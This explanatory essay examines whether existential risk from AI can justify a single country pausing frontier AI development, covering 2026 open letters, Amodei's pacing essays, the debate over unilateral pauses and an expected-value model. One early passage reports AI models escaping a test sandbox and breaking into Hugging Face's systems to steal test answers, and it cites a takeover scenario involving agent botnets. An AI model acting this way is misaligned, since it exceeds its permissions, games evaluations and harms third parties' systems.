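# Whether existential risk can justify a unilateral pause on frontier AI

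## The question and the situation in late 2026

A unilateral pause on frontier AI is a halt by one country to the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence, without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same. The idea arises when a government believes both that frontier AI may kill everyone and that a rival will keep building it. Continuing adds to the danger, but if the government stops, the rival may cause the same catastrophe alone, or may avoid it and become the stronger power. In most discussions, the government is that of the United States, where the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are based, and the rival is China.

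### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training and research that would surpass them. A pause on developing it need not affect existing chatbots and coding agents. The larger fear concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains that matter, which nobody has yet built. In September 2026 President Trump told government agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so a US government document that uses the term may be about AI of any kind.

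Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count as such a loss, and fear of one is one reason people give for not letting a rival get ahead. A country's lead is how far ahead it is, usually measured in months. Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival.

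A unilateral pause may be open-ended or conditional. A conditional pause ends if rivals have not followed by a stated point, which limits how much the pausing country can lose. In a mutual pause, the leading countries agree to stop together, which is much easier to justify because none of them falls behind. People who would sign a treaty with China may still oppose pausing alone, yet they are often mistakenly counted as supporters of a unilateral pause.

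### Why the two short answers fail

The usual objection to stopping alone is that others will build the technology anyway. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a national security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, finds "a collective fatalism" throughout the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. Martin writes that an indefinite pause is not practical for anyone who accepts this.

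But even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence sooner or later, it could matter a great deal whether that happens in three years or in ten, and whether researchers have learned to control such systems by then. The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, that is, extracting their capabilities to build models of their own. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Chinese developers do rely on American models, even in part, an American halt would leave them with less to copy. Officials in Washington and Beijing can also each argue that the other side will build superintelligence anyway, and if both act on that argument,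 both countries will build it.

People who favour a pause argue that no strategic advantage is worth a serious chance of extinction, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a unilateral pause may not reduce that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is one in five while two countries race. If it would still be one in five with only the rival racing, pausing removes no risk, however high that chance is. If it would fall to one in ten, pausing halves the risk.

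Both answers therefore leave out how much difference one country's pause makes. The residual risk is the existential risk that remains when one country pauses and its rivals continue. Anyone arguing for pausing alone has to show that this risk is lower than the risk of racing by enough to justify the strategic loss, which is the military, economic and political power that the pausing country loses relative to its rivals.

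### From the July letter to the November essay

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The models attacked a target that nobody had told them to attack, but this was not loss of control in the full sense, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

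On July 28, with the breach still in the news, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that development. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signers asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for one to begin. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford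 of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The letter is therefore weak support for a unilateral pause. It is better evidence that people close to the work take the danger seriously, though it is harder to say how many do. According to a count that Mowshowitz cites, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers make up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or been on holiday.

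The signers also wrote that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the companies increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, yet each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Within one country, a law can end such a contest by binding every company at once. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, which raises the question of whether one of them should pause alone. The two countries may not really be in a prisoner's dilemma, since a country gains little by going ahead if what it builds destroys it too.

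In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), echoed the warning. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with bringing such concerns into the mainstream. An opinion column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), replied that a famous employer is no substitute for specifics about which decisions endangered people and what evidence establishes the danger. The demand is fair, because Coxon's warning is one informed insider's judgement, and informed insiders disagree widely about the odds. Even someone who fully accepts his view of how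 large the danger is would still not know how much of it an American halt would remove.

Days later, on September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which treats slowing down as a job for governments. Amodei gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei thinks has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as the ones in that breach, but more capable, might within six to twelve months take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

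Amodei also explains the purpose of a slowdown, and advocates of a pause can use this part of the argument. In 2023, when an open letter first called for a pause, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from studying them. Current models show the failures that researchers need to understand. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. However, the slowdown must not let China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures Amodei backs to prevent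 this, including continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day. President Trump disagreed, calling the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China and adding, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that hurried regulation would lose the race. The CBS News article *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports these reactions along with comments by Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who does not think the US government considers AI safe. Wang said that when American leaders think about AI and China together, their first concern is technological competition.

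The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on September 14. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Neither the ministry nor the newspaper denied the danger. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for building safeguards against AI risks faster. According to Wang, Beijing rejects a slowdown that it sees as an American attempt to assert dominance. ABC News quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute on the difficulty for China: if the United States wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation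 look like?"

Guo was responding to an essay that called for both slowing down and keeping China behind, so the ministry's words should not be read as China's answer to a unilateral pause. No American government has offered to stop first, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later in the month. They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, but did not address the speed of development. Trump said afterwards that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and gave the American lead as the reason, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).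 On September 29, six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not commit any of them to slow down.

### Pacing and pausing

Amodei has said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. In a second essay, published on November 30, he outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes one possible form, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, replied that slowing down is not enough.

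The two policies differ partly in their effect on the lead. A country that paces itself intends to stay ahead throughout, while the lead of a country that pauses alone shrinks each month and eventually disappears unless the rival also stops or has setbacks. Over short periods the difference is smaller. If the rival's speed stays the same, a year at half speed shortens the lead by six months, as does a complete halt of six months. A short conditional pause by a country that is well ahead may therefore resemble firm pacing more than an open-ended halt.

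In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is specific to a unilateral pause, and the other two would count just as much against a mutual one. Mowshowitz therefore asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. The question is worth asking any opponent of a unilateral pause, because an objection to going first requires evidence about rivals, while an objection to stopping at all requires evidence about the technology's safety and benefits.

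A government considering such a proposal first needs to know which pause it is judging and who actually supports that one. It then needs a method for comparing the risk a pause removes with what the country gives up by pausing, followed by estimates of how much existential risk falls when one country stops and the others do not, and how much power that country loses to the rival. These are different kinds of harm, so the government must decide how much worse extinction is than domination by a rival. It must also decide whether the expectation that others will build frontier AI anyway justifies building something it believes could kill everyone. It should settle these questions before asking whether the rival might follow, what happened when states gave up weapons or tests first, and what rules for starting and ending a pause would make the commitment hold.

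## Kinds of unilateral pause and who supports them

A unilateral pause can take several forms. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead of China and halts frontier AI development without waiting for China to do the same. It might stay halted until somebody can show that going further is safe, however long that takes. It might set a date six months away and restart then if China has not also paused. It might use its lead to do safety research and restart just before China catches up. Or it might stop at home while using export controls, sanctions or, at the extreme, military force to make China stop too. These policies would have very different results if China kept developing AI at the same speed.

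| Kind of pause | What ends it | What happens to a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional stop | Good evidence that it is safe to continue | China draws level after a year and then moves ahead |
| Conditional pause | A stated date, if China has not followed | Six months remain after a six-month trial |
| Lead-spending pause | China's approach | Nearly all of it goes on safety research |
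| Stop with enforcement | Good evidence that it is safe to continue | It shrinks for as long as the pressure on China fails |

These kinds can overlap. A six-month trial by a country a year ahead is a conditional pause that also spends only part of the lead. But their purposes differ. A conditional pause is meant to change what the rival does, so strong evidence that the rival will never follow removes most of the reason for it. A lead-spending pause provides time for research on controlling AI, even if the rival ignores it.

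### Who defends which kind

The unconditional stop got its current name from an opponent, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. In autumn 2026 he published a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously are morally obliged to stop, employees who take it seriously should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each should do so whether or not the race would continue without them. For countries, Alexander imagines a future United States that stops while China keeps racing.

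Only that third plank is a unilateral pause by a country. The definition also describes SURA as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", which advocates are unlikely to accept as a description of their view. Mowshowitz comes closest to defending the general idea, and opens with the advice "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." Mowshowitz thinks anyone who continues needs a very good reason, but such a reason could exist. The advice is also for people who build AI, so it does not commit Mowshowitz to supporting an American pause, however short, if China does not pause too.

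The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives the clearest defence of a conditional pause, in which training resumes if others do not stop too, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He thinks Alexander's objections fail against this kind of pause.

Alexander had described a lead-spending pause in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Pause For Thought*, under the name "Surgical Pause". The leading companies would wait until they were close to dangerous AI, then pause and use up their lead on safety work. A single leading company could in theory do this without help from governments or competitors, although cooperation would give it more time. Alexander thought the obvious problems were that the companies might not know when they were close to dangerous AI or how large their lead was.

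Anthropic has moved towards this kind of pause. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In early 2026 it loosened the promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The company explained that policy had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth. It is still willing to pause when it has a significant lead.

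The plainest statement supporting a stop backed by force comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place. He told Alexander that one should "obviously be willing to risk war" if a foreign laboratory is working towards superintelligence. He also objects strongly to his own side building it. Together, these views suggest stopping at home and enforcing the stop abroad, but the remark leaves open what a government should try before risking war, and whether it should halt its own companies before threatening foreign ones. A treaty whose members agree to enforce it against outsiders would be a different proposal, because the main powers would have stopped together.

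### The dispute over "Against SURA"

According to Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's post, Alexander supports trying for a global pause, which he calls Plan A and considers the best option. Plan C, the fallback, covers everything people would do without a global pause. Alexander expects Plan A to fail, so Plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. The sensible course is then to argue for a global pause while keeping Plan C viable, and Alexander objects that SURA destroys Plan C.

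Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes the fallback in four steps. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the serious companies agree to pause (or the leader pauses alone, if only one is left in front). They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes the plan, but his description of the last step matches a phrase he quotes from Alexander.

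The second and third steps are a lead-spending pause. Alexander, the best-known critic of stopping unilaterally, therefore favours halting without the consent of trailing rivals. The disagreement with SURA is largely about when to stop and for how long, though the label "unilateral" can obscure this.

Plan C depends on careful people being in front at the critical moment, but they are also the people most likely to follow advice to stop now. A company that doubts the danger will not halt because someone calls building AI unethical. If the worried companies halt and the worried employees leave, the people who worry least will lead frontier development. Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar economic argument. Monitoring a model during training costs money, and delaying a risky step takes time, so a company can do these things only if it has a lead and some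 market power. Decker thinks that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Decker's argument works only if leaders use their advantage for safety. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and so has less reason than Alexander to want an early stop. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that the views are independent of the sponsorship.

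Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's case than the reply's tone suggests. Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope may lie in the fallback, given how uncertain the situation is, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. Mowshowitz also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everybody carried it out in full, but nobody expects that. An advocate can actually bring about only a few more resignations or somewhat more pressure on a company. Mowshowitz thinks such small changes could either help or harm Plan C, and reasonable forms of SURA might even help it.

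One reason is that the same work often serves both plans. Convincing companies that alignment is hard mostly helps Plan C, and educating politicians mostly helps Plan A, but Mowshowitz expects each to help the other plan somewhat. Alexander also argues that SURA harms the prospects of a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks that is probably false and finds it obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm draw attention to the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that a departure can attract attention, as Mowshowitz claims, but not that the attention leads to a pause.

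They also disagree about how popular the position is. Alexander sees a consensus for SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have long discussed AI risk. Mowshowitz says that even a mild version that includes some fallback is a minority view in those communities, and that the full version is rare.

Habryka criticizes Plan C itself, calling it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve alignment with an expected lead of six to twelve months and then declare the end of history. Alexander thinks a really good version of the plan would very probably work. Much of the disagreement over SURA comes from this difference, because the more likely someone thinks the fallback is to succeed, the more they have to lose from damaging it.

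In answer to the remark about war, Alexander told Habryka that such considerations apply only in the small fraction of possible futures in which the US government is very worried about alignment and China is not. This matters most to a government. If he is right, an American government will seldom need to decide whether to pause alone, because by the time it is worried enough to want a pause, China's government will probably be worried too. That would make a mutual pause more likely, but his answer doesn't help a government decide what to do in the exceptional case.

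Buterin objects for a different reason, though he claims only medium confidence in any of his argument. He thinks Plan C and open American chauvinism about AI amount to the same thing in practice. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we must build it first. Buterin prefers to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a rule he traces to Alexander's own older essays on tolerance. He suspects that in the average conflict, both sides have good grounds for thinking they are right.

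This objection applies to countries at least as well as to companies. A Chinese government that believed its own developers were the careful ones could adopt Plan C for the same reasons as an American one, and each would then have to accelerate to protect its planned pause from the other. Unlike plain racing, Plan C includes a halt before the most dangerous step, but this difference is real only if the halt would happen.

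The companies' records give reasons for doubt. Anthropic weakened its promise under competitive pressure. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI wrote into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. So a company can stop alone and at its own expense. But outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway.

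Alexander replied to Buterin that he wants a mutual pause first, including governments, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepts that the companies may fail to agree, but he rejects pressing whichever side is better to "unilaterally surrender" once bargaining has failed. In comparisons reprinted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he argues that a person can hate war without asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, and can want a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons without wanting one country to scrap its arsenal while its enemies keep theirs.

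Pace answers with other cases. In one, you are the government of Mexico and discover that drug cartels are arming to overthrow you. A group of citizens is arming too, and they plan to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether you would reward the citizens or arrest them once you had stopped the cartels. In another case, Pace changes the nuclear comparison so that firing more than a hundred warheads would cause human extinction, whoever fired them. One country races to build enough warheads to blackmail the world, and another races to do it first.

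The Mexican government has authority over both groups, as the US government does over OpenAI and Anthropic, so the case supports a law that stops the careful companies along with the careless ones. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so Alexander's example of disarmament fits the international problem better. The fit is imperfect because an unused arsenal can protect its owner, whereas people who fear loss of control think that building superintelligence could kill the builder. Pace's altered version includes this danger.

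### What changes when a country stops

Alexander's main fear loses some force when the party that stops is a country. If one careful company pauses, it loses ground to less careful companies in the same country. A national law stops them all at once, so the most cautious American developer loses no ground to the least cautious one. That leaves the comparison between American and Chinese developers. To rely on the same argument, an opponent of a national pause would have to show that Chinese developers would handle the dangerous stage worse, not only that they are behind.

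The change does less to answer a second version of the worry. If a country uses six months of its lead on a pause now, it has six months less for a pause later, when models are more dangerous and researchers could learn more by studying them. The country could then be racing hardest when it most needs to slow down.

The essay *AI pause: the case for ASAP* gives two replies. The first is that nobody can stop at the exact moment it becomes important, so people who plan to wait will move further into danger while they try to stop. The second is that a pause now would make a later one more likely, because it would counter the belief that pausing is impossible, which is a major obstacle, and the mechanisms for pausing would already exist. The essay is about pausing in general. For a country acting alone, the second reply holds if the early pause goes well. If rivals gained ground and the public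 saw no benefit, the government might instead conclude that it should never try again.

### Irving's design

Irving proposes that a company stop work on making its models more capable and announce that it has done so. A company could do this tomorrow. The halt can cover only frontier training runs, all of them, or it can include the small-scale experiments that help improve later models. The choice matters because a company that stopped only the large runs could keep finding better methods and jump ahead as soon as it restarted.

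The company writes its own definition of the pause, based on its existing teams and projects. Irving thinks this is much easier than drafting a definition that several companies can accept, and less disruptive to other work. The company also says it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition so that it gradually becomes compatible with what they do, which could turn it into a shared definition.

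Capabilities staff keep their jobs and move to alignment and products, and training resumes if the pause does not cause others to pause. These two provisions respond to Alexander's post, which, as Irving reads it, treats stopping as careful developers leaving the field for good. Irving calls this a straw man and says that Alexander admits as much deep into the post. A company that keeps its staff, sells its existing models and can restart loses some months of progress but can still carry out Plan C.

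Irving's remaining argument concerns a proposal to ask each company to promise that it will stop if the others do. "Conditional pause" can mean either this promise or Irving's own design. Under the promise, every company keeps building until there is enough agreement to stop. In Irving's design, one company stops first and resumes only if the others have not followed. Many people think the promise must be easier, and it does seem to ask less, since no company has to go first.

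Irving denies that a promise to stop if competitors stop is strictly easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to decide whether its competitors have really stopped, or are about to, and how they will respond to its own decision. The evidence is ambiguous, and interpreting it requires game theory (reasoning about what others will do given what they expect of you). Companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that simply stops doesn't have to make these judgements on the first day.

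Irving's design still requires the company to decide, when the trial period ends, whether its rivals have followed. This may be hard to judge, since a rival may have halted one large run while moving staff to another project. The design postpones that difficulty and keeps the company paused while the evidence is unclear, whereas companies waiting on a mutual promise would keep building. This makes a pause easier to start, but it doesn't ensure that the company will judge its rivals' response correctly.

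Irving writes mainly about companies, and his arguments carry over to countries to different degrees:

- **The right to resume** carries over well. A country can set an end date in law, and a limited trial costs it less than an open-ended stop. Restarting may be slower than in a company, since officials and legislators would have to agree that the trial had failed.
- **The self-made definition** carries over in part. Washington would not have to negotiate one with Beijing before starting. But it would need a rule for several companies with different teams and methods, and each would look for gaps in it, so most of the convenience of using one company's internal structure disappears.
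- **Moving staff to safety work** carries over least. A chief executive can reassign researchers. A government can forbid a training run and pay for alignment research, but it cannot ordinarily order a private company's employees to do that research, and some of them might take jobs abroad.
- **The doubt about conditional promises** is weaker for countries. States make promises of this form in arms treaties and employ intelligence agencies to watch one another. They would still find AI hard to watch. As Anthropic wrote in June, in a post that the Los Angeles Times quotes, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

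A country also gives up a smaller part of its lead than Irving's company would in a trial of the same length. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google might overtake it within months, and it would then have little to resume with. When the United States stops all its developers together, the nearest rival is further behind.

### Who has asked a country to stop alone

Alexander made fun of the confusion between mutual and unilateral pauses in March 2026, months before the quarrel over SURA. In his Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a transparent and enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause while China races ahead. The supporter finally says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and asks anyone who disagrees to name the people who want one.

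The dialogue quotes three prominent advocates. PauseAI, which Alexander calls the biggest activist group in the field, is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and adds that China would need to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, says there that he is not asking any one country to give up AI research alone and lose ground. He wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country is at a disadvantage when it agrees to stop. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of pause protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and an international pause follows. Krueger points out that the US does not pause unilaterally at any step. By "conditional pause" he means a promise to stop if others stop. Anyone who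 read the term in Irving's sense would mistake him for a supporter of going first.

It would be equally wrong to say that any of them opposes all action by a single country. PauseAI's word "primarily" leaves room for national measures, and a group can urge individual countries to act now while still seeking a treaty. Requiring safety tests or tracking the sale of advanced chips would not stop frontier AI development, so a group that asks for those measures is not asking for a unilateral pause. It would be asking for one if it wanted a country to ban the training of more capable models before any other country had agreed to do so.

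Alexander's dialogue and his later post are in some tension. In March almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause, but by autumn SURA had become increasingly popular, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's view. Opinion may have shifted after the breach at Hugging Face in July and the resignations that followed. The dialogue is also about what the United States should do, while most of the argument over SURA is about companies and their staff. Someone can think that every decent researcher should leave Anthropic and that the United States should stop only together with China.

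Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, shows why the distinction is necessary. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." That is close to Alexander's second plank, about employees. But Shapira, himself a member, introduces PauseAI US as an organisation dedicated to an international treaty. Elmore's harshness towards people who work in the industry is not evidence that she wants the US to halt while China continues.

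Industry leaders who speak favorably of a pause say more openly that they mean a mutual one. The television interviewer Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. In the clip, which Shapira replays in *Special Report*, Hassabis replied, "I think so," and added that coordination would be hard. In its June post, Anthropic likewise asked for a system in which governments and developers decide collectively when to slow down.

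Many well-known scientists have signed public appeals that neither endorse nor reject a unilateral pause. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months that would include all key actors. In 2025 Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement does not specify whether one country should impose the ban if others refuse.

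Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, is friendlier to acting alone than most. In a passage that appears in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, the policy researcher David Manheim had argued that a halt by one company or country is not credible without assurances, would probably fail to affect the wider race, and would give an advantage to the least responsible actors. Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, objects that "not credible" sounds too strong. He calls a voluntary and temporary moratorium an obviously good idea, but thinks that by itself it would do little to improve the odds of survival. He supports it as a first step, and it would be a stretch to read this as a call for the United States to stop for as long as the danger lasts.

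Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest towards national action. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes a pause, reports that in August 2026 he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development and threatened that the Senate would act if they did not. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are also promoting a bill that, according to the piece, would outlaw both the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports. They say this will "stop a global race".

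An American law of that kind would take effect without China's agreement, and its export ban would put some pressure on developers abroad, so it resembles a mild form of a stop with enforcement. But Sanders's stated aim is to end the race everywhere, which is different from saying that the United States should stay halted if other countries keep racing. A ban on new computing power would slow American frontier AI, perhaps severely, but would not halt it, because companies could still train more capable models in the data centres they already have.

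## Calculating whether a pause is worth its cost

Expected value is the usual method for comparing policies with uncertain results. You list each policy's possible outcomes, give each outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, and add up the products. For a country deciding whether to race or to pause alone, three outcomes are enough to begin with: humanity goes extinct, it survives with the country ahead, or it survives with the rival ahead. For simplicity, suppose the rival keeps developing frontier AI at the same speed whatever the country does.

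### The formula

Let extinction have the value 0 and a safe future with the country ahead the value 1. These numbers only set the scale. A safe future with the rival ahead has the value 1 − L, where L is the share of the future's value lost if the rival ends up ahead. If L is 0.05, that future keeps 95 percent of the value. If L is 1, it is as bad as extinction. Choosing L requires both a forecast and a moral judgement.

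Let R be the existential risk if the country races. Humanity then survives with probability 1 − R. Let q be the chance that the country ends up ahead, given that humanity survives. The rival ends up ahead in the other surviving futures, so the average surviving future is worth 1 − (1 − q)L. Multiplying this by the chance of survival gives the value of racing:

Racing = (1 − R) × (1 − (1 − q)L)

If the country pauses alone, the residual risk R′ takes the place of R, and the chance of ending up ahead changes from q to q′, which is normally lower:

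Pausing = (1 − R′) × (1 − (1 − q′)L)

The pause pays if the second figure is larger. Some algebra turns this into a condition on how much risk the pause must remove:

R − R′ > (1 − R) × (q − q′) × L ÷ (1 − (1 − q′)L)

On the right, q − q′ is the chance of leadership that the country gives up, and L is the value of leadership. The factor 1 − R appears because leadership has no value if everyone is dead. The division makes the requirement somewhat stricter, because the rival often leads in the extra futures that a pause saves.

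Two of these definitions are easy to misapply. Existential risk usually includes permanent worldwide tyranny, so the risk that the rival would impose one should be counted in either R′ or L. Counting it in both makes the pause look worse than it is. The chances q and q′ apply only to futures in which humanity survives. Suppose a pausing country has a 30 percent chance of getting ahead and would then run no risk, while a rival that got ahead would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Humanity survives in 86 of 100 cases and the country leads in 30 of those 86, so q′ is about 35 percent.

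### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that racing carries a 25 percent existential risk, that a racing country has an 80 percent chance of ending up ahead if humanity survives, and that a pause would cut that chance to 30 percent.

The first case takes a mild view of the rival, with L at 0.05. Racing is worth 0.75 × 0.99, or 0.7425. After a pause, futures in which humanity survives are worth 0.965 on average. Pausing is better than racing if the chance of survival is above 0.7425 ÷ 0.965, or about 77 percent. R′ must then be below about 23 percent, so reducing the risk by two percentage points is enough.

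With L at 0.3, racing is worth 0.705 and the average surviving future after a pause is worth 0.79. R′ must now fall below about 11 percent, so the pause has to remove more than half of the risk. If L is above about 0.45, even a pause that removes all the risk is not worthwhile in this example, because the country would lose more by giving up its likely leadership than humanity would gain in safety.

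That ceiling depends on how dangerous racing is. The table keeps q at 0.8 and q′ at 0.3.

| Risk if the country races (R) | R′ must be below, if L = 0.05 | R′ must be below, if L = 0.3 | L above which no pause pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | No pause pays | 0.19 |
| 25% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 48.7% | 40.5% | 0.83 |

If R is above 62.5 percent, a pause that removed all the risk would be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the rival's victory is as bad as extinction.

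The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is large, and a pause that only uses up an existing lead should cause a much smaller one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a West two years ahead of China pausing for 1.9999 years. If the West stayed ahead, q′ would equal q, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, and the pause would be worthwhile if it removed any risk at all.

A pause can make sense even when the danger is small, if it only slightly lowers a country's chance of ending up ahead. *Pause from behind losing heroically* defends pausing for a few months to bring a takeover risk of 1 or 2 percent much closer to zero. Suppose that the risk is 1.5 percent, that the pause removes all of it, and that the country's chance of ending up ahead falls from 80 to 75 percent. The pause is then worthwhile if L is below about 0.28.

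### Why the drop in risk decides the matter

In the earlier case, where R is 25 percent and L is 0.3, racing is worth 0.705. If a pause leaves a residual risk of 5 percent, pausing is worth about 0.75 and the country should pause. If it leaves 20 percent, pausing is worth about 0.63 and the country should race. Two people who agree on R, the danger of racing, can therefore still disagree about pausing because they expect different residual risks.

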